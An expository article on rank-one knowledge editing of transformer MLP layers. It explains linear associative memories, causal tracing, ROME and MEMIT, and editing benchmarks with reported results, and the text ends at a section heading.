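# What rank-one editing shows about MLP layers as linear associative memories

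## How a linear memory stores facts, and where a transformer might have one

A large language model can complete the phrase "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Whatever it needs to do this is in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Knowledge editing changes such an answer by altering some of the weights without further training. Rank-one editing does this with one simple change to one matrix. It assumes that the matrix works as a linear associative memory, which means that multiplying it by a vector representing the subject gives a vector representing what the model has learned about that subject. These edits often work, but they also fail in characteristic ways, and researchers disagree about what the successes and failures show about how models store facts. The disagreement depends on mathematics from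 the early 1970s and on what counts as a successful edit.

### The MLP layer of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. At every token position the model carries a running state, h, and each block adds two vectors to it:

h_new = h_old + a + m

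The vector a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The vector m comes from the MLP layer, which many papers call the feed-forward layer and which processes each position separately. Blocks only add to the state, so what one block writes remains available to later blocks unless something cancels it. After the last block, the model converts the state at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Attention can't draw on later tokens, so the last token of a name is the first position where the state can reflect the whole name.

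The MLP layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

m = W·σ(W_fc·h)

In the formula, h is the running state after the block has added attention's contribution and rescaled the result. The first matrix, W_fc, is the up-projection, which expands h into a longer vector, typically four times as long. The function σ then acts on each entry separately; a common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The second matrix, W (papers write it W_proj or W_down), is the down-projection, which brings the vector back to the length of the state, d. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) count 8d² weights in each MLP layer and 4d² in each attention layer, which puts two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters in its MLP layers.

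The formula has two steps. The first computes the vector k = σ(W_fc·h) and contains all the nonlinearity. The second computes m = W·k, which is only a matrix multiplication (plus, in some models, a constant vector). If a transformer has a linear memory, this second step is a natural place to look for it, with k as the key and m as the value that the matrix returns. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.

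### Storing pairs by adding them up

Two papers from 1972 describe how a single matrix can hold many pairs of vectors at once. To store a key k with a value v, form their outer product vkᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. To store more pairs, add their outer products together:

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

To look something up, multiply M by its key. For the key k_r, the result is

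M·k_r = v_r(k_r·k_r) + the sum, over every other pair p, of v_p(k_p·k_r)

If the keys have length one, the first term is exactly the stored value. The remaining terms are error, which Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, called crosstalk. Each one adds another stored value, scaled by the dot product between that value's key and the key in use. Crosstalk vanishes when the keys are all perpendicular to one another, but a space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions.

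Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, reached the same matrix from neuroscience. In the model, one group of neurons projects to another, and each synapse changes in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends. After the model learns many pairs, the synaptic strengths are a sum of outer products, one for each pair. No synapse belongs to any one memory, which is why Anderson called the memory "interactive". For uncorrelated patterns, the signal-to-noise ratio for recognizing a stored pattern is the number of neurons in a group times the number of connections each neuron receives, divided by the number of stored pairs.

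Kohonen also showed that such a memory depends little on any particular entry. In a simulation with 140 inputs and 4,000 randomly placed memory elements, he superimposed two patterns in the same matrix. Using a fragment of either pattern as the key retrieved most of that pattern. A linear memory is therefore distributed, with each fact spread across many entries of the matrix.

### Removing the crosstalk

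An example with two facts shows the problem. Suppose the keys are k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length one, with values v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). The keys overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. The sum of the two outer products is the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by k₁ gives (1, 0.6) instead of the correct value, (1, 0). The error, (0, 0.6), is the second fact's value multiplied by the overlap.

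The following year Kohonen (1973), writing with Matti Ruohonen, gave a better rule. Put all the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the values likewise in V. Then, instead of adding up outer products, choose the matrix W that makes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖² as small as possible. The solution is

W = VK⁺

where K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K, the closest thing to an inverse that every matrix has. Recall is perfect whenever the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. They no longer have to be perpendicular.

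In the example, W has the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). It returns exactly (1, 0) for the first key and exactly (0, 1) for the second, because the top row is perpendicular to the second key and the bottom row is perpendicular to the first.

If the keys span the whole space, the least-squares solution can also be written as W = VKᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹. The first factor, VKᵀ, is the sum of outer products from the 1972 memory. The second is a correction that depends only on the key covariance, C = KKᵀ, which records how the keys overlap. Editing methods rely heavily on C because they can use it in place of a list of the stored keys, which nobody has.

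With the correction, recall is more sensitive to errors in a key when the stored keys are similar. If the second key is moved closer to the first, to (0.96, 0.28), the rows of W become roughly (1, −3.43) and (0, 3.57). Recall is still exact, but a small disturbance in the second coordinate of a key now comes out more than three times as large in each coordinate of the answer.

There is also a hard limit. Add a third fact to the same two-dimensional memory, with key (0, 1) and value (1, 1). No matrix can satisfy all three pairs. The least-squares compromise returns (0.58, 0.06) for the first key instead of (1, 0), (0.70, 0.90) for the second instead of (0, 1), and (0.44, 1.08) for the third instead of (1, 1). The damage falls on every fact, the old ones included. (Whether real models pack in more items than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, is a question for later.)

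Language models are trained by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the weights, rather than by Kohonen's formula. But each correction to a linear layer is itself a sum of outer products of the layer's inputs with error signals. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to rewrite any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a key–value system over its training data. In that formal sense every down-projection is an associative memory, but so is every other linear layer, so the claim doesn't distinguish down-projections from the rest. The pairs in that construction are training inputs and error signals. The claim that there is a key for the Space Needle, and that W maps it to what the model has learned about the Space Needle, is much stronger.

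### One neuron as a memory, or the whole matrix

The idea that MLP layers are memories entered the study of language models in a different form, with Geva and colleagues treating each neuron, meaning each entry of the middle vector, as its own memory. A neuron's key is its row of weights in the up-projection, and its value is its column of weights in the down-projection. The neuron fires more strongly the more closely the incoming state matches its key, and the layer's output is the sum of the value vectors, each weighted by its neuron's activation.

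They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, ten per layer, they retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated the neuron most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, most patterns were superficial. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". More patterns in the upper layers concerned meaning, and one neuron in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

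The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of possible next words, and checked whether the top word was the one that actually followed the text that most strongly activated the neuron. This almost never happened in the first ten layers. From layer 11 upwards the rate rose to about 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still leaves the great majority of neurons without a match. A layer's output also combines the values of many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

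The experiment shows that neurons detect patterns in text and that hundreds of them produce outputs together, but it does not show that any single neuron holds a fact about a named subject. The per-neuron reading is still used to interpret models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same decomposition and compares it with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break a model's activations into more readable parts.

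Rank-one editing relies on the reading in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which also describes a key–value memory but treats the whole down-projection matrix W as the memory. Its key is the entire middle vector k, which holds the activations of all the neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues treat each neuron's fixed row of weights as a separate key. In the idealized form of this memory, W = VK⁺.

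The layer's arithmetic is the same on both readings, and the per-neuron reading is a special case of the linear one. If each stored key activated exactly one neuron, and a different neuron for each key, the keys would be perpendicular, each value would sit in its own column, and there would be no crosstalk. The linear reading drops that restriction, so a key can point in any direction, a fact can involve thousands of neurons, and two facts can share most of them.

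We should also expect keys to share active neurons. With ReLU no activation is negative, so two keys are perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both. If each of two inputs activated a random tenth of 4,096 neurons, they would still have about 40 in common. Keys in such a layer therefore overlap, and a plain sum of outer products would have crosstalk everywhere. If W is a linear memory, it would need to be something like the least-squares kind to limit this crosstalk.

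### The first edits

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, were the first to use this idea to edit a network. They treated the weights of one layer of an image generator as a linear associative memory and looked for the change that would give one key a new value while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. A user could copy a treetop onto a church dome in one picture, and the edited network would then generate trees growing out of towers in new pictures too.

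One of their experiments compared editing individual neurons, or units, with editing a direction across many of them. The church generator sometimes produced watermarks, which it had learned from stock photographs. Among 1,000 images from the unmodified network, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. Switching off the 30 units most correlated with the watermarks removed all of those in the middle but left 6 at the bottom. Switching off 60 units left 4 and began to distort the rest of the picture. A rank-one change to a single layer removed all the watermarks, so they were easier to remove by editing a direction than by switching off a list of units. This is only one case, in an image network, but results like it made the approach attractive. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the method to image classifiers, for instance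 to make a network treat wooden wheels like ordinary ones.

### Facts, and the tests for changing them

Researchers who edit language models in this way usually define a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object with a new one, o*. Triples have a direction, and Meng and colleagues found that the statement leading from the Space Needle to Seattle and the one leading from Seattle to the Space Needle need separate edits.

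Editing papers commonly report three scores. Efficacy measures whether the edit works on the prompt used to make it. Generalization measures whether it also works on paraphrases of that prompt, and specificity measures whether other facts stay unchanged. Most of the scores come from two collections of test facts.

zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, began as a question-answering dataset. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 records from it, each containing a statement to edit, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact. An answer counts only if it is the model's top prediction, which is a strict standard. The specificity score is weak, though, because the unrelated fact is a random one. Unedited, the model GPT-2 XL got 24.2% of those facts right, and after edits by seven different methods the figure was always between 23.2% and 24.9%. Meng and colleagues concluded that the score barely registers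 damage, since edits are most likely to spill over to similar subjects.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test whether an edit also changes related facts. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false fact to insert, such as a landmark being in the wrong city, because a model may already assign some probability to a true correction. Each record has two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the original object. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the neighbours might include the Louvre, which should stay there. Meng and colleagues chose these neighbours because their internal representations are close to the edited subject's, which makes a linear edit most likely to affect them. CounterFact's specificity score therefore tests for crosstalk, in the terms used for linear memories in 1972.

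CounterFact's scoring rule is more lenient than zsRE's. An edit succeeds if the new object is now more likely than the old one, and a neighbourhood prompt passes if its old object is still more likely than the new one. Suppose an edit is meant to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and afterwards the model gives Rome 3%, Paris 2% and some third word 40%. The edit counts as a full success, although the model would not answer "Rome". In unedited GPT-2 XL, the false object is already more likely than the true one in 22.2% of records, and 78.1% of neighbourhood prompts pass. An editor that left every neighbour untouched would therefore score only about 78%.

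CounterFact's overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity, so one low score pulls it down sharply. An editor that scored 100.0, 97.0 and 5.5 on these measures got 14.9 overall, where a plain average would have been 67.5. Meng and colleagues also measured how much the probability changed, and checked whether longer generated text stayed fluent and consistent with the new fact.

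The lenient comparison has remained the norm. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025), *HiEdit* (2026) and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) all score efficacy on CounterFact by whether the new object is likelier than the old. Some later work uses a stricter test. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) count an edit as successful only if the new object is the model's most likely output, though they tested invented facts about 2,048 numbered entities in small models that they trained themselves. An efficacy of 99% can therefore mean that the new object was likelier than the old in 99% of cases, or that it was the most likely output in 99% of cases, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

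The number and order of edits also affect what a test measures. The simplest procedure edits one fact, scores the model, and restores the original weights before the next edit. Batch editing solves for many facts together and changes the weights once, so the calculation can account for overlap among the new keys. Sequential editing, which some papers call lifelong editing, makes edits one after another, perhaps thousands of them, without restoring the weights. Each edit starts from the matrix produced by the earlier ones, including any errors they introduced.

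## The view that one MLP matrix is a key–value store

Meng and colleagues made the best-known case that a single down-projection can act as a store of facts. They first altered a model's internal states while it completed a factual sentence, to find which states the answer depended on. They then altered the weights that produce those states, to test whether the model would give a new answer, including to reworded questions. Most of the experiments used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and some used GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters. Both models are small and old by current standards, but the view began with these experiments, and later editing methods still build on it.

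### Tracing a fact through the model

Causal tracing, the method for the first step, compares three runs of a model. Suppose the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record its internal state at every layer and token.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the usual variation among such vectors, so the model loses much of the information about what the subject is, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
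3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one layer and one token they put back the state from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues as usual.

If restoring a single state makes "Seattle" likely again, that state must carry information the answer depends on. The drop in probability from the first run to the second is the total effect of the noise. The increase from the second run to the third is the indirect effect of the restored state.

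Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The correct word had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, for an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the state at each layer and token position, one at a time. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt had strong effects, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from there. But states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also had strong effects. These peaked at layer 15 (counting from zero), where restoring one state brought back 8.7 points on average, almost half of what the noise had removed.

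The last subject token in this prompt is "Needle", and the words about location come after it. Attention in GPT-2 XL can't use later tokens, so the state at "Needle" can't be an answer to this particular question. It's more plausibly a collection of things the model has learned about the Space Needle, from which later steps select the city.

The researchers next tested whether MLP layers or attention put that information there. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where its effect peaked at about 8 points around layer 32.

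"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tests whether early states affect the answer through the MLP layers above them. The experiment restored a state at the last subject token but held that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no such difference. The lower states therefore seem to matter because middle MLP layers turn them into something the answer needs, a process that is complete by the upper layers.

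Individual facts don't always follow the average. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". For Madame de Montesson's place of death, it was "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of a fact about her.

### The localized factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues hypothesized from these traces that models recall facts in MLP modules, at middle layers, while processing the last token of the subject. On this account, each middle MLP layer receives a state that identifies the subject and adds to it some of the properties the model has memorized about that subject. These additions build up over several layers, and attention in the upper layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

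"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also makes a bolder conjecture, that the middle layers are interchangeable and any one of them could store any fact. The conjecture is based on earlier evidence that changing the order of transformer layers makes little difference. Without an assumption like this, it would be odd to edit just one layer, since restoring any single MLP layer had almost no effect. If the layers are interchangeable, an editing method can write to any of them without finding the one that holds the fact, as long as what it writes outweighs what the others add.

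Later work supports the third part of the hypothesis best. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts through Mamba, a language model that has no attention or MLP layers, and again found strong effects in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token. They suggested that this happens because models read from left to right, so a model can't recognize the subject and use that recognition until the end of the name.

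Left-to-right reading can't be the whole explanation, because the same site appears in models that read in both directions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two left-to-right transformers with two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides. In all four, the early effect peaked at the last subject token. Among the facts each model was most confident about, restoring this site recovered 85.9% of the lost probability in LLaMA-3-8B and 77.0% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 52.6% and 31.0% in the two diffusion models. Left-to-right reading may therefore concentrate recall at the end of the name without being necessary for recall there.

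The evidence for the first part, that MLP layers do the recalling, is less secure. One worry is that the noise gives a model vectors unlike any it processes in normal use. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP test on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, comparing noise with swapping each subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLP effect near layer 16, two to five times as high as with swapped subjects, depending on how many layers they restored together. The peak no longer stood out when they swapped subjects. They also found that restoring several MLP layers together makes the effect look more concentrated than adding up the effects of single layers does.

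Zhang and Nanda didn't conclude that the results with noise were an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. The two tests also measure somewhat different things, because swapping in the Colosseum still leaves the subject a landmark, whereas noise can hide even that. But the figure of 6.6 points for MLP layers was measured with noise and over runs of ten layers, so it's a poor guide to how much of a fact those layers hold.

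Model families may also differ. Meng and colleagues saw early attention play a larger part in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. Choe, Cho and colleagues traced 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the familiar MLP pattern, but in Qwen models, and DeepSeek models derived from them, restoring early attention outputs had the larger effect. They concluded that Qwen models recall facts mainly through early attention.

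Their other measurements make this less clear. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, they restored a state while keeping either the MLP or the attention output corrupted, each at the layer where its effect was most concentrated. Corrupting the MLP output reduced the recovery by 83.6%, and corrupting the attention output reduced it by only 8.3%. Choe and colleagues think that information gets around a blocked attention layer. When they set attention outputs in five consecutive early layers to zero, the model did produce fewer words associated with the subject. However, attention also joins "Space" to "Needle", so blocking it could stop the model from recognizing the subject at all. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, Park and Jo found that MLP layers made the main contribution and early attention a secondary one.

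### Deriving the edit

A trace shows which states matter during recall, but not how the weights store information. To test how they store it, Meng and colleagues built an editor called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. They adapted its update from Bau and colleagues, who had to find part of it by numerical optimization in their image generators. ROME edits an MLP's down-projection, which is purely linear, so the whole update has an exact formula.

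Suppose W is the least-squares memory for a set of keys K and values V. It then satisfies

WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

The edit should make a chosen key k\* return a new value v\*, with as little error as possible on everything already stored. In symbols, find the matrix Ŵ that minimizes ‖ŴK − V‖² among all matrices for which Ŵk\* = v\*. The standard technique for minimizing under a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, introduces an unknown vector Λ and gives

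ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes the unknown list of stored values:

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C then gives the update:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The change is a column vector times a row vector, which is why it has rank one. Λ follows from the requirement that Ŵk\* = v\*:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The numerator of this fraction is the residual, the difference between the target value v\* and the value the matrix currently returns for k\*. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the edited matrix returns exactly v\* for k\*.

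The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key k, the output after the edit is

Ŵk = Wk + p(v\* − Wk\*), where p = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The number p is the whitened overlap between the edited key and k, and it gives the share of the edit that reaches k. At p = 0 the output for k does not change, and at p = 1 it moves by the full residual. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that ordinary keys use heavily and more to those they rarely use, so the edit is mostly in directions where it changes other keys' outputs least.

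The earlier two-key memory shows the difference this makes. Its keys are k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), its values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its matrix W has the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). If the second key's value changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1), the residual is (1, 0).

With C, the direction of the edit is C⁻¹k₂ = (0, 1.25), which is perpendicular to the first key. The edited matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1.25). It returns (1, 1) for the second key, as intended, and still returns (1, 0) for the first.

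Without C, the direction is k₂, and the new matrix has the rows (1.6, 0.05) and (0, 1.25). It also returns (1, 1) for the second key, but it now returns (1.6, 0) for the first key instead of (1, 0). The first key's output has moved by 0.6 times the residual, where 0.6 is the dot product of the two keys.

This complete protection is possible because the memory has no more keys than dimensions. If it also holds a third key, (0, 1), then C changes, and every direction that overlaps the second key also overlaps at least one of the other two. The formula still gives the smallest total disturbance, but the same edit now moves the first key's output by 0.6 of the residual and the third key's by 0.8, exactly as it would without C.

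The derivation assumed that training had made W a least-squares memory, but this assumption is unnecessary. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) states ROME's goal as making the new key return the new value while keeping the matrix's outputs for the old keys close to what they are now, whatever they are. This goal leads to the same update. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) extends the goal to MEMIT, ROME's successor that writes many facts at once, except that MEMIT doesn't require each new value to come out exactly. The algebra would therefore work on any matrix, including one that stores no facts, so any evidence about memory has to come from how the edited model behaves on paraphrases and neighbouring facts.

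### Choosing the key and the value

The formula uses C, k\* and v\*. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. The keys came from every kind of token, not only subject names, so the "old memories" that ROME protects are the matrix's outputs on ordinary text. Multiplying C by a constant does not change the update.

For k\*, they ran the model on text ending in the subject's name and recorded the MLP layer's hidden activation at the name's last token. This activation depends partly on the words before the name, so they averaged it over texts with random beginnings. They describe using 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but their listed experiment settings use 20. The exact number hardly matters, since ROME's overall CounterFact score was 89.2 with either 20 or 60 prefixes and fell only to 86.1 with none.

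The value v\* takes more work to find, because nobody knows in advance which vector represents "is in Paris". Meng and colleagues searched for one by gradient descent. They replaced the MLP layer's output at the last subject token with a candidate vector, ran the rest of the model, and adjusted the vector over at most 20 steps until the model completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris". The weights stayed fixed during the search. The rank-one update then changed W so that the subject's key would produce this vector. The whole edit took about two seconds on one GPU.

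The search also aims to preserve the subject's general character. Bau and colleagues had noted that the direction of the update, C⁻¹k\*, depends only on the key and C, and that the new value enters only through Λ. In ROME the key represents the subject alone, so questions about the Space Needle's city and its architect use practically the same key and get practically the same output from W. The new vector has to serve for both, and one chosen only to produce "Paris" might erase the fact that the Space Needle is a tower. To reduce this risk, the search penalizes changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The penalty doesn't check any other particular fact about the subject.

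v\* comes from a search, not from the model's own store, so a successful edit shows that the later layers can turn some vector at this point into the new answer. Researchers dispute whether it also shows that the old fact was stored there.

### How well the edits worked

On zsRE, ROME made the new answer the model's top prediction in 99.8% of cases, and simple fine-tuning did so in 99.6%. The two methods differ more on CounterFact.

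Meng and colleagues compared ROME with several other editors. Fine-tuning trains one layer's down-projection on the new statement, and constrained fine-tuning also limits how far each weight can move. KE and MEND train a separate network to predict the weight change. Knowledge Neurons finds the neurons that seem tied to the fact, usually ten or fewer, and changes their weights. The results below cover 7,500 CounterFact records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J.

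| Model and editor | Overall | Efficacy | Generalization (paraphrases) | Specificity (neighbours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 35.6 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| KE | 52.2 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
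| GPT-J, unedited | 23.6 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 25.5 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 68.7 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 63.2 | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 91.5 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME was the only editor that did well on both paraphrases and neighbours. It lowered the neighbour score by 2.7 points on GPT-2 XL and 4.1 on GPT-J. Fine-tuning carried over to paraphrases but also changed most of the neighbours. Constrained fine-tuning preserved the neighbours but worked on only about half of the paraphrases. Training MEND on CounterFact made its edits carry over to paraphrases, but they also changed nearly all the neighbours.

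ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL were much stronger than CounterFact's lenient scoring requires. On the prompt used for the edit, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points, so the model nearly always gave the new answer. On paraphrases, the average gap was 62.7 points, so the 96.4% success rate there overstates the edit's strength. MEND's average gap on paraphrases was only 12.2 points.

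Knowledge Neurons, which changes a handful of neurons, barely raised efficacy above the unedited model's, while changing a direction across all the neurons worked almost every time. This favours the view that a fact is stored across the whole matrix rather than in a few neurons, though a better way of choosing neurons might narrow the gap.

The rank-one form of ROME's edits can't by itself explain why it did better than the other methods, because KE also predicts rank-one changes and MEND works with rank-one pieces of the gradient. ROME differs from both in where it edits, how it chooses the key and its use of C, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

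Text generated by the edited models gives a better idea of how far an edit reached. After ROME moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL generated text that included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings. The edit mentioned no lake, so the model had combined the new location with information it already stored about Scotland. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model's text named the physician Joseph Lister as his collaborator. The text still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy, much as before the edit. When KE and MEND were used to make the same change to Curie, the resulting text also made Millikan a medical scientist.

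ROME also had failures. When it made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL generated one passage in which the game was a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift", which the penalty in the search for v\* is meant to prevent. They saw less of it in GPT-J.

### Where the edits worked

If tracing had found the place where the model recalls facts, edits there should work better than edits elsewhere. Meng and colleagues tested this by applying ROME to GPT-2 XL at each combination of layer and token position. Edits at the last subject token worked best, while edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, changed facts about related subjects, or both. At the last subject token, generalization and specificity were best in the middle layers. Generalization peaked at layer 18, close to the centre of the MLP effect in the traces,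 which was at layer 17 or 18.

The best evidence for the view is that two experiments, one that changed only activations and one that changed weights, pointed to the same token and nearly the same layers.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tests editing attention by fine-tuning the attention weights at layer 33, where attention had its strongest effect. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model gave the new location when given the original prompt, but still called the tower a symbol of France when asked what it is. After a ROME edit, it called the tower the symbol of Rome and placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica. This fits the idea that MLP layers recall facts and late attention only passes them on. But the two edits differed in method as well as location, so the method could account for some of the contrast.

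The best layer depends on the method. Meng and colleagues found that the best layer for fine-tuning GPT-2 XL was layer 1, or layer 0 with the cap on weight changes. Both are far below the traced region.

Later sweeps confirm the choice of token more clearly than the choice of layer or module. Park and Jo found that edits to both of their diffusion models worked best at the last subject token and much worse after the end of the subject. The best layers overlapped with those found by tracing but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits instead. Rank-one edits can also succeed without an MLP layer. In Mamba, Sharma and colleagues got high scores by editing any of three matrices over a range of early and middle layers. Edits worked best on the matrix that writes each block's output into the running state, as a down-projection does in a transformer.

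### What Meng and colleagues concluded

Meng and colleagues took the match between traces and edits as confirmation that middle MLP layers store facts. They wrote that it suggests an accurate understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how", where the "how" is the linear memory. If W maps a subject's key to that subject's properties, then replacing one value should change the subject's facts under any wording and leave other subjects unchanged, and the edits largely had this effect.

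Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME to text from models edited with constrained fine-tuning, for 50 inserted facts. They judged ROME's text more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as the fine-tuned models' text, but they also judged it less fluent about 1.3 times as often. The two methods had scored almost equally on the automatic fluency measure, which mostly detects repetition.

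Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. It inserts one fact at a time, in one direction only. They tested only associations between a subject and an object, not logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They also warned that a model will keep making up plausible but false details after a successful edit.

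## Writing thousands of facts in one step

ROME writes one fact, but a least-squares memory can store many new pairs in a single calculation. If a down-projection works as such a memory, one change to it should be able to write thousands of facts. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* with MEMIT, which wrote 10,000 facts into a model at once.

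### The batch update

Let K₁ hold the keys of the new facts, one per column, and V₁ their target values. K₀ and V₀ are the keys and values that the matrix already stores. As in the derivation of ROME, the old weights W satisfy

W·K₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ

The new weights, W + Δ, should be the least-squares solution for the old and new pairs together:

(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the unknown V₀:

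Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ

Writing R for V₁ − WK₁, and giving the old knowledge an adjustable weight λ, leads to MEMIT's formula:

Δ = R·K₁ᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

R contains the residuals, one column for each fact. The product RK₁ᵀ sums one outer product per fact, as the memories of 1972 did. The inverse then corrects for crosstalk, using K₁K₁ᵀ to account for overlap among the new keys and K₀K₀ᵀ to account for the old keys. Each new fact can add one to the rank of the change, so the change no longer has rank one.

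Like ROME, MEMIT estimates K₀K₀ᵀ from Wikipedia text, using the average of kkᵀ. It multiplies this average by λ, which acts as the number of old keys because a sum over n keys is n times their average. Meng and colleagues set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for GPT-NeoX, while *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses 4,000 for a LLaMA model. These settings are workable compromises rather than estimates of how many keys the matrix processed in training, since the models trained on many billions of tokens. In GPT-J, raising λ protected other facts and kept the text fluent, but fewer new facts were stored successfully, and the overall score peaked at a λ of about 10,000.

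Because MEMIT doesn't require exact values, its edits can fall short of their targets. For a single fact with key k, the update is ROME's multiplied by q/(λ + q), where q = kᵀC⁻¹k and C is the average of kkᵀ. Across ordinary text, the average of q equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. With λ at 15,000, a typical key would get about half of the intended change. Keys that point in unusual directions have a larger q and get more of the intended change. This shortfall is one reason to edit several layers.

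### Dividing the change among layers

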